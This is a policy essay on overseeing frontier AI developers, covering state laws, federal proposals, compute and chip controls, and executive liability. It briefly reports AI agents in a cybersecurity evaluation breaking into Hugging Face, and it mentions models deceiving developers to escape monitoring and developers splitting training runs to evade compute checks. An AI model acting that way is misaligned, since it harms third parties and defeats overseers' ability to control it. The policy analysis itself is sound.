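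New York differs more in who oversees developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the broad rulemaking and enforcement powers that the act gives to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. A new office there will administer the law, and the law firm Davis Polk notes that the attorney general can also enforce some provisions. New York has thus put the comparison with banks into practice, though the department's experience is in financial supervision. Accounts of the penalties differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, while the governor's announcement in December 2025 gave $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

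Illinois became the third state to enact such a law in July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar, except that Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this requirement a significant step beyond the other two laws.

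Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must assess whether the company has given senior staff enough authority to carry out its safety framework. The company then publishes the audit report with redactions. Developers must also report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a privately held developer must tell the state who owns 5% or more of it.

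Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will operate in those states as well as in others. This is probably true of paperwork, since a company has little reason to write different safety frameworks for different states.

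### Four invented developers

Examples make it easier to judge whether these triggers cover the right companies. The four developers below are invented, and all sell their models in both California and the European Union.

| Developer | Yearly AI research spending | Revenue last year | Staff | Largest training run (operations) | EU AI Act: 10^25 | SB 53: 10^26, then $500 million revenue | Sample statute: $1 billion research spending |
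|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $12 billion | $20 billion | 5,000 | 3 × 10^26 | Caught | Caught, all duties | Caught |
| Birch | $2.5 billion | $3 billion | 900 | 6 × 10^25 | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Cedar | $700 million | $40 million | 150 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Caught | Caught, basic duties only | Missed |
| Dogwood | $60 million | $15 million | 40 | 8 × 10^23 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

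Alder resembles the present leaders, and any sensible trigger would cover it. Birch is the most awkward case for the states. It spends billions and might have one of the best models in the world, but it trains efficiently enough that none of its models has exceeded 10^26 operations, so it has no obligations under California's law. A single model above that threshold would make Birch a large frontier developer, and it would then need a safety framework, though only for its models above the threshold.

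Cedar is a well-funded laboratory that has hardly begun to sell anything. Its largest model used twice as much compute as Birch's, but because its revenue is small, it doesn't have to write a safety framework and isn't subject to the penalty clause. SB 53 also uses the previous year's revenue, so if Cedar earned $5 billion in 2027, it would become a large developer only in 2028. The $1 billion trigger can apply sooner because it includes planned spending, although a company can understate a plan more easily than falsify its accounts.

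The EU threshold covers every developer except the smallest, partly because it is so low that even Meta's largest Llama 3 model, now far behind the frontier, exceeds it. That may be acceptable, because a provider can contest the classification.

No trigger automatically covers Dogwood. It may have built a harmless customer-service model or one that can design viruses, and its budget doesn't show which. The European Commission could still classify the model as a systemic risk if it knew about it, and President Biden's revoked order would have covered the model if Dogwood had trained it mainly on biological sequences. None of the triggers depends on the number of staff.

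### The federal proposals of 2026

The three state laws mostly require a company to write down its own safety rules and follow them, so a company with weak rules can comply fully. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, makes this criticism in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 plan for a federal law. The law would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Of the invented developers, it would cover Alder and probably Cedar. It would again leave out Birch, unless the regulator lowered the compute threshold, as the plan would allow.

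Under ARI's plan, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for the companies' safety frameworks and raise them over time. Each framework would have to address biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that escape human control. Each company would also name an officer responsible for its framework. Examiners would check whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private firms might later help check compliance, but only the government would judge whether a framework is good enough. ARI models these examinations on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks.

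Senior officials could order a company to immediately stop developing or using a dangerous model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Without such a request, an order like the one against Fable 5, which lasted 18 days, would have expired after three. The law would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

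This is the most complete answer so far to the weakness of the state laws, but it depends on examiners who mostly don't exist yet. ARI acknowledges that the government probably couldn't continuously examine every developer and risk as the number of both grew, so it foresees private verifiers, with the company choosing one and the government eventually assigning another. A company that chose both might look for lenient ones.

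Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a second set of federal proposals at the end of November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles for a law, which Parekh reports would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
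- Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators with access close to an employee's would check the company's safety practices.
- A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
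- A qualified agency would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

In an article on the wider proposals, Parekh calls the second and fifth principles together "something close to a license to train". They are much stronger than anything in the state laws, and they apply to particular models even though the law would cover only certain companies. The plan therefore brings back much of what Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped to avoid, because someone would have to decide when a model is "significantly more capable" than the last one and when a company's safety measures match the model's abilities.

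Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the first three principles but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgments about what to block, given the poor state of risk assessment. He still thinks the government should have the power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh their own profits against the public's safety. He also considers the waiting period too short. His group's forecasting model suggests that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, though the estimate is very uncertain.

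Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than a federal law in most areas. This is a change from Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed leaving states the subjects, such as child safety, that fall outside the federal law's safety functions. ARI would also let states add stricter rules. If Congress allowed this, a frontier company would have a federal supervisor and several state ones, as large American banks often do.

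### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Courts also oversee companies, though usually after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage came from the company's own testing rather than a customer's use of a product. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

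The break-in probably wasn't a critical safety incident under SB 53. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but not if it does so in a test designed to provoke that behavior. General law has no such list, so the state can argue that OpenAI was careless without showing that anyone was hurt in a way the legislature foresaw. But the suit is less than three weeks old, and it isn't yet clear what a court would require of a developer.

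The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and Axios reported later that month that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC's authority over unfair or deceptive practices is decades old and covers companies of every size. Anthropic said that the inquiry might force it to change how it designs its models. An investigation with that effect would influence a company more than a $1 million fine, even if it never led to a penalty.

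Liability has no threshold, so a victim can sue Dogwood on the same terms as Alder. But Dogwood, with $15 million in revenue, would go bankrupt long before it had paid for $1 billion in damage, so its owners might reasonably worry no more about a billion-dollar disaster than about a hundred-million-dollar one. Even Alder may not be careful enough, because some disasters would cost more than the company is worth. A lawsuit may also fail because nobody can show which company's model an attacker used.

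A separate dispute is whether obeying safety rules should protect a company from lawsuits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have excused a developer from liability for critical harms caused by ordinary carelessness, rather than intent or recklessness, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Amodei opposes any such protection. He argues that companies should pay for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz quotes and endorses this passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

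### Small developers, split firms and incumbents

A company-based trigger misses small developers with dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and admit that they "do not have any very good answer". If only a few companies behind the frontier were building risky biological models, for instance, a second law with its own trigger could cover them. If thousands of people had such models, perhaps only strict controls on possession and use would work, and those would threaten personal liberty. In that case, Ball and Ramakrishnan would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. California's lawmakers took a similar position in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need more legislation.

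The reply is reasonable but incomplete. New dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the largest companies, so by supervising them the government should at least learn what will soon be within a smaller developer's reach. But that warning helps only if someone uses the time it provides, and the state laws don't require anyone to. Dogwood is a serious gap in this approach, and lowering the spending threshold would not close it without also covering hundreds of harmless companies.

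Large developers might also try to avoid a trigger by splitting up. Birch could divide its $2.5 billion in research among three companies, each spending about $830 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long handled such tricks, for example by treating companies under common control as one. They add that an attempt would be obvious because there are only a handful of firms at the frontier. Their sample wording doesn't cover affiliates, but California's revenue test includes them, and a federal law could easily do the same.

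Companies without a common owner are harder to deal with. Suppose one firm pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and sells it to an unrelated firm, which adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model is above California's threshold, but neither firm did that much training itself, and it isn't clear from the act's definitions that either is a frontier developer. Firms could make such a deal for ordinary business reasons, which would make it harder to treat as evasion.

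The objection about incumbents is that the leading companies will help write the rules and then benefit from them. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports Amodei's answer that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help their smaller competitors, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training cost. The triggers partly support his claim, since Cedar has light duties in California and Dogwood has none. If the paperwork and audits cost a company $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for one that had just crossed the $500 million line and about a hundredth of a percent for Anthropic. This is a real disadvantage for the smaller company, but it probably wouldn't drive it out of business. A waiting period for the most advanced models might even help the companies that are behind catch up.

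Exempting small companies leaves open who should write the rules for large ones. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. In a later essay, Amodei partly meets this objection by asking for a government agency that could stop his own company's training runs. ARI would let developers contribute to the standards but not write them. That division will be hard to maintain because most people who know what a frontier developer can feasibly do still work for one.

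## The case for overseeing chips and cloud services

Frontier developers employ most of the people who understand frontier development, but every developer depends on other companies for its chips. A government that doesn't want to rely on a developer's account of its own work can go to those suppliers instead. There are few of them, and they sell a physical product that has to be manufactured and shipped.

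The supply chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names Samsung and Intel as the only other makers of the most advanced processors as of 2023. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it in use. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all of this memory. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, though Google and Amazon also design their own. Among the cloud companies that rent out the finished chips, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held most of the data centers outside China that could train large models, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*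 (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Smaller "neoclouds", which specialize in renting out AI chips, now compete with them.

For an overseer, the number of alternatives at each step matters more than exact market shares. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts one to three companies at many steps of this chain. By comparison, each good that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. However, the companies furthest up the chain know the least about how the chips will be used. ASML, for example, can't tell which models will be trained on chips made with its machines.

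Anthropic's accounts show how much a developer depends on its chip and cloud suppliers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Anthropic can pay only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, and it can't earn that revenue without chips to answer customers' requests. But the suppliers depend on Anthropic too. A cloud company that has built data centers for one customer would lose a great deal of business by cutting that customer off, so it may be reluctant to enforce rules against it.

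### Four properties of compute

Data, algorithms and trained models are files, and anyone who has a copy can make another. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because so few firms produce it. Excludable means a seller can keep a chip from a particular buyer, which is much harder to do with an idea.

A rough calculation shows why large training runs are detectable. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 40,000 chips working for more than ten weeks. With cooling and other equipment, those chips might draw 55 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. The local power company would notice, although Ansari points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from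 other computing, such as climate simulation.

A government could use these properties to learn who can build frontier models, to steer chips toward projects it favors, or to stop a developer that breaks the law. Sastry and colleagues describe a dozen mechanisms, from an international chip registry to training runs that start only when several parties approve. They say they disagree about which would be desirable.

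Proposals to oversee chips and cloud services focus on training because compute offers much less control afterwards. Running one copy of a finished model takes relatively few chips, so an overseer would struggle to find every copy of a stolen or published model. A frontier training run still needs a large cluster, though developers need less compute each year for the same result.

### One large order at a cloud company

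*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what customers say about their activities, and enforce rules by refusing service. Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger lists, check identities and deny boarding.

Suppose that Cedar, the invented laboratory with $40 million in revenue, wants to rent 40,000 H100s for 100 days to train its largest model. A know-your-customer check, which takes its name from banking, might go as follows:

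1. The provider establishes who owns and runs Cedar and what it wants the chips for, and looks for the names on government blacklists.
2. It calculates the most that Cedar could do with the order. The chips could run for 96 million chip-hours and perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the provider records the order as one that could cross the 10^26 threshold.
3. Once training starts, the billing system adds up chip-hours. It issues a warning at half the threshold, on day 36, and another at the threshold itself, on day 72.
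4. The provider checks whether power use and network traffic look like training.
5. The regulator compares the provider's record with what Cedar has reported about its model.
6. If Cedar has reported nothing and ignores a demand to do so, the regulator orders the provider to suspend its account.

The provider never reads Cedar's code or data. To bill its customers, it already collects most of the information needed for this check, and it suspends those who don't pay. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, would have required part of the check, but only for foreign customers.

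The fourth step is weaker than its reported accuracy suggests. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. The classifiers would also raise false alarms about honest customers. If 20 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were AI training, and the classifier misjudged 5% of the training jobs and 5% of the rest, it would correctly flag 19 jobs and wrongly flag 49.

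Cedar could also rent 10,000 chips from each of four providers. Each provider would then see at most 3.5 × 10^25 operations, well below the American threshold. Ansari notes that this is hard to detect unless providers share information. A regulator could solve much of the problem by adding up each customer's totals across all providers, which is why the first step has to establish who really owns a company. Splitting one training run between distant sites is also technically difficult. Startups have done it over ordinary internet connections, but only with models of up to 10 billion parameters, about a fortieth the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. As the methods improve, a regulator will rely more on these combined totals.

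### Export controls and the December bills

The chip rules now in force mostly concern who may have the chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Trump administration had loosened the chip limits by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200.

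Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers have found ways around the controls. US officials suspect Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, of helping China obtain restricted chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without importing them.

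Congress is now close to tightening the controls. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defense bill:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The bill also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers.
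- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including ASML's, and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls.

Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, first endorsed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one the measures needed. Congress hasn't yet voted on them, but they will probably become law because it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

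The Commerce Department has issued its own rules on remote access. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, says they concern Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. They took effect on November 19, according to *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025 to verify the location* (2026), from the news-summary site AiSeek. The rules matter for oversight more generally because they cover the use of chips as well as their sale.

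### Finding out where a chip is

On November 30, Nvidia said neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which helps show where their chips are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system already covers more than 100,000 chips, about two and a half times as many as Cedar ordered. The software estimates location partly from signal delay.

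A server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded question that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometers away. The chip's owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough for a worldwide network, which would cost less than $1 million over several years.

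Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET, a Georgetown University research center, as saying that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. It adds that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. That accuracy is enough to show that a chip has left Malaysia for China, though it might not distinguish Singapore from the nearest part of Malaysia. But a location check can't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent a chip that never leaves its approved building in Malaysia, and only the cloud company's customer records would show this.

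The Chip Security Act may not require even this much. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal experience, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a security mechanism, and periodic on-site audits would count as one. Rehman objects that smugglers could move chips before an audit they knew was coming. Surprise audits would be an easy improvement, and the department could probably require them without a change to the bill.

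### Which hardware checks are ready

Proposals for governing compute often mention chips that count their own operations or switch themselves off. Ansari reviewed 20 such mechanisms and rated how close each is to practical use. Several received different ratings for their simpler and more ambitious versions. The table gives the main examples.

| Readiness | Observing and verifying | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|
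| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, trade data, on-site inspections | Closing cloud accounts, export controls, compute reporting rules |
| Near-term | Know-your-customer checks, chip registries, location checks by signal delay | Limits on cluster size, wider controls on chip production |
| Needs research | Counters on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model | Off-switches, remote disablement, licenses built into the chip |
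| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Chips that can't join large clusters |

These are one researcher's ratings of published work, not test results. According to these ratings, most of what an overseer can use today depends on records that companies already keep or on a refusal to sell. The mechanisms that would let two rival governments check on each other without much trust still need research.

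Some of these mechanisms, such as an off-switch, are still years away. In one off-switch design, thousands of small security blocks across the chip each disable a piece of essential circuitry unless an authority keeps renewing a license. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up only half a percent of an H100. However, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, plus four more years before enough chips with them are in use. On that estimate, a project that began in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, would be ready between late 2031 and 2034.

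The off-switch also wouldn't have to be unbreakable. Ansari argues that defeating it should cost a company more than complying, and that an attack by a government should leave evidence for inspectors. A well-equipped state laboratory could alter individual chips with specialized tools, but altering thousands would be impractical. A hidden weakness introduced at the factory would be a much more serious threat.

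### What suppliers can't see, and whom they favor

Critics of cloud oversight point out that chip-hours are a poor measure of what a model can do. Heim and colleagues concede that a provider that can't see a customer's code or data can't confirm what went into a model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Cedar's provider could show that Cedar had become a frontier developer under California law, but not that Cedar had tested the model for dangerous abilities. The provider's evidence would still be useful, because the regulator would know whom to question and could check Cedar's own count of the computing it used.

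The gap is wider for small models and for inference compute. Dogwood, the smallest of the invented developers, could train its model on 1,000 H100s in about 23 days, and the order would hardly stand out at a large cloud company. A second paper, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), suggests that extra inference compute might let a model trained with 10^24 operations match one trained with 10^26. Cloud companies could keep records of inference compute too, but they would have to monitor huge numbers of small requests, which would intrude far more on privacy. They would also learn nothing about an open-weight model running on its user's own machine.

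Several developers also own their data centers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud business and builds Gemini, so a rule that applied only to rented compute would not cover it. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company that supplies itself. That closes the legal gap, but Google would then be reporting on itself, and a cloud company is useful to an overseer mainly because it is independent of the developer. A regulator would need other evidence, such as records of chip deliveries, electricity bills and inspections. In Google's case, the outside suppliers that could confirm its figures are further up the supply chain.

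Other suppliers are independent companies but still have a stake in how AI developers fare. Nvidia and Amazon have invested in OpenAI, and Google supplies cloud services to Anthropic while competing with it. A provider with discretion over whom to report might overlook a violation by a company it has invested in and act quickly against a rival's. Heim and colleagues expect limited effects on competition because the rules would cover only the very largest customers, but those are the customers with these ties. It would be better to give providers almost no discretion. They would count chip-hours by a fixed method and report them automatically, and only a public official could order a suspension.

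Large suppliers can also influence the rules. Last year, Nvidia successfully lobbied to keep a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defense bill, and Senator Jim Banks says it spent $5 million on the effort. Nvidia now runs the tracking system for its own chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that the company's new head of compliance will answer to Huang and the board. That is reasonable for a company, but the government will still need some way to check the results.

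### Foreign substitutes

If China can't buy American chips, it has more reason to make its own. Ansari describes a game-theory model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's innovation and very lenient ones let the rival evade them. The evidence on China's progress is mixed. One author Ansari cites says Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in key areas, while another describes chips that approach recent Western designs. In 2024, Belfield reported that most assessments put Chinese self-sufficiency years or even decades away.

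The MATCH Act is one answer, since a country can't easily replace foreign chips without the machines to make them. But the act depends on help from allies with money at stake. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, and negotiators have already softened the bill to let companies keep servicing restricted machines there with American permission. China's embassy in Washington said in July that the measures would disrupt global supply chains.

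This objection applies mainly to bans. A cloud company's record of chip-hours gives an American developer little reason to switch to Chinese chips. The developer might move some work to a country with looser rules, so the major chip-hosting countries would need to keep similar records. In the longer term, both bans and record-keeping depend on there being few suppliers. If the hardware for off-switches arrives in 2034, some buyers may have other suppliers by then.

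### Denying compute and shaping conduct

A supplier's greatest power is to refuse to supply a developer, but this power is hard to adjust to the severity of a violation. A ban on new sales leaves a developer with every chip it already has, so it slows the next model more than the current one. Suspending a cloud account works immediately, but developers train models and serve customers with the same kinds of chips, often in the same data centers. If a regulator cut off all of Anthropic's rented compute because of a late safety report, Anthropic's customers would lose their service too. Developers would therefore believe the threat only after a very serious violation.

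Belfield would make this power more useful by attaching conditions. Only developers that accepted government oversight could accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run, and the same principle could apply to countries. Suppliers already set conditions on a small scale. A headline from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. A provider that refuses loses its partner status, a much milder sanction than losing its chips.

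But somebody else has to write the conditions and check whether developers meet them. Heim and colleagues therefore present their proposal as a supplement to the regulation of developers. The December bills contain no such conditions for American developers. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei has asked Congress to pass all three, which is easy for Anthropic to support because they would hold back its Chinese rivals. The bills could still improve safety in the United States, since American companies could slow down with less risk of falling behind if their foreign competitors were short of chips. Whether they slow down depends on decisions inside those companies. If Cedar's safety team found a serious problem and its managers ignored the warning, the cloud company's record of chip-hours would not show it.

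## The case for holding named people responsible

Suppose managers at Alder, the largest of the invented developers, ignored a warning like that and broke California's law in the process. The state could fine Alder up to $1 million, a trivial sum for a company of its size. Shareholders would bear the cost, and the managers who made the decision might lose nothing.

A company acts only through people, so a law could put those people at risk instead of the company. An executive who might lose her career or go to prison has a reason to ask, before she approves a release, which tests the staff skipped. The company can raise her pay to cover a fine, unless the law forbids that, but nobody else can serve her prison sentence. The approach also suits a small agency. If each of ten frontier companies named ten senior people, the regulator would have only 100 people to track.

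### Why blame thins out across a team

It is much harder to work out who deserves the blame after something goes wrong. Thompson (1980), a political theorist, studied this problem of many hands among government officials. He argued that the usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group, both distort the idea of responsibility.

Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, applied the problem to software. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the four levels at which she found it: nobody in a company makes all the development decisions, separate groups write separate parts of a program, programs depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds another layer, because developers often build on models that other teams have trained.

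Suppose Alder releases a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, and investigators trace the harm to five decisions. The data team kept published hacking guides in the training text because defenders use them too. The reinforcement learning team rewarded the model for completing security exercises. The testers examined a version from two weeks before the release because the final one arrived late. A product manager loosened a filter after customers complained about refusals. An executive approved the release after reading a one-page summary of the test results.

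Each of the five has a plausible excuse, and arithmetic makes the excuses look better than they are. Suppose the chance of such a break-in was 1% at first and each decision doubled it, so that it ended at 32%. Any one decision alone would have raised the chance by one percentage point. Judged separately, the five people account for 5 points of a 31-point increase, and nobody answers for the other 26. Thompson (2017) reaches the same conclusion in *Designing Responsibility* about oil spills and bank failures, where the damage exceeds the sum of what individuals could fairly answer for.

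People inside AI companies may also expect someone else to deal with the risk. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) describes engineers who leave social questions to managers or compliance staff, managers who think mainly of revenue, and ethicists who advise but have no real say. The confusion may sometimes be deliberate. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites research suggesting that companies strategically introduce many hands into AI supply chains. AI agents could make things worse because a group of interacting agents has a many-hands problem of its own, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out.

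Thompson thinks the individuals should still be held responsible. The excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because, if it excused one person, it would excuse everyone. Ignorance is also a weak excuse for a senior official. Alder's executive only needed to know that people skip steps when a model is late, and to check whether they had, even if she couldn't foresee that the testers would use an old version.

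But even strict blame leaves part of the harm unassigned, so Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance whose job is to find and correct faults in the organization itself. If they neglect that job, everyone knows they are to blame, no matter who made the final mistake. The overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which he admits conflict because much of the best information comes from friends in the organization.

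### Three legal tools

British banking law comes closest to Thompson's proposal. Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required a bank to assign each major area of responsibility to a senior manager, whom regulators must approve. The manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing that the statements leave no gaps. When the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager if they show that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bank is not allowed to pay the manager's fine. Under such a law, Alder's regulator would know before the release who was responsible for testing.

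The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certification for each annual and quarterly report. They must also certify that they have evaluated the controls that bring important information to them. Willfully certifying a false financial report is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic's share offering brings its chief executive under this law, although the certifications cover what investors read, not whether a model is safe. The weakness of this approach is that prosecutors must prove what the signer knew. Alder's executive could honestly certify that, to her knowledge, the tests had gone well.

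The American responsible corporate officer doctrine removes that defense for some offenses. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, after inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse. He had delegated the cleanup to subordinates, but prosecutors had to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. He was fined $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak. Executives can still avoid liability by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

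### Did they change what executives do?

Both sides are more confident than the evidence warrants. When Britain's bank supervisor evaluated the Senior Managers Regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the rules had improved individual behavior. But firms have an obvious reason to tell their supervisor this, and nobody could observe how the same banks would have behaved without the regime.

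The regulators have fined few senior managers, but one case resembles Alder's. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that failed, leaving many unable to use their accounts. The banking supervisor later fined the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he hadn't made sure that the main supplier was ready. The bank paid £48.65 million. Abarca's fine was small for an executive, but it was for a specific failure to check, which is the behavior an overseer of AI testing would most want to change.

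The results for Sarbanes-Oxley are mixed. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the act, companies manipulated their profits less through accounting entries and more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. The study can't separate the effect of the signatures from that of the rest of the act, but it suggests that AI developers might respond to a certificate about testing by moving risk to whatever the certificate leaves out. HealthSouth's Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive charged under the act, was acquitted in 2005 even though five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

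Prosecutors use the responsible-officer doctrine too rarely for anyone to measure its effect on food safety.

### Volkswagen and Boeing

Volkswagen equipped about 11 million diesel cars with software that turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an emissions test. In 2017, American courts sentenced James Liang, an engineer who had helped design the software, to 40 months in prison and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had dealt with regulators, to seven years. American prosecutors charged the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but Germany doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. A German court opened his trial in September 2024 and soon suspended it because of his health. The same court convicted four former managers and engineers in 2025 and sentenced two of them to prison.

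Only one person at Boeing faced criminal charges over the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Prosecutors accused Mark Forkner, a technical pilot, of misleading regulators about the flight-control software involved. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing had settled the criminal case against it for $2.5 billion. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job but left with about $62 million, and later paid $1 million to settle claims that he had misled investors.

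In both cases, the people who did the technical work were easier to hold responsible than those who ran the company. This may partly reflect real guilt, since Liang helped write the software. But prosecutors also need proof of intent, and engineers leave evidence of it in code and emails, while executives receive summaries. An AI law that simply made reckless development a crime would probably have the same bias. Assigning each risk to a senior manager in advance reduces this bias, because the regulator can start from the manager's duty instead of having to find an incriminating message.

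### What AI laws ask of individuals

None of the three American state laws on frontier developers makes an executive personally liable. California came closer with an early version of SB 1047, which required a senior officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Lawmakers removed the perjury penalty in August 2024, before the governor vetoed the bill.

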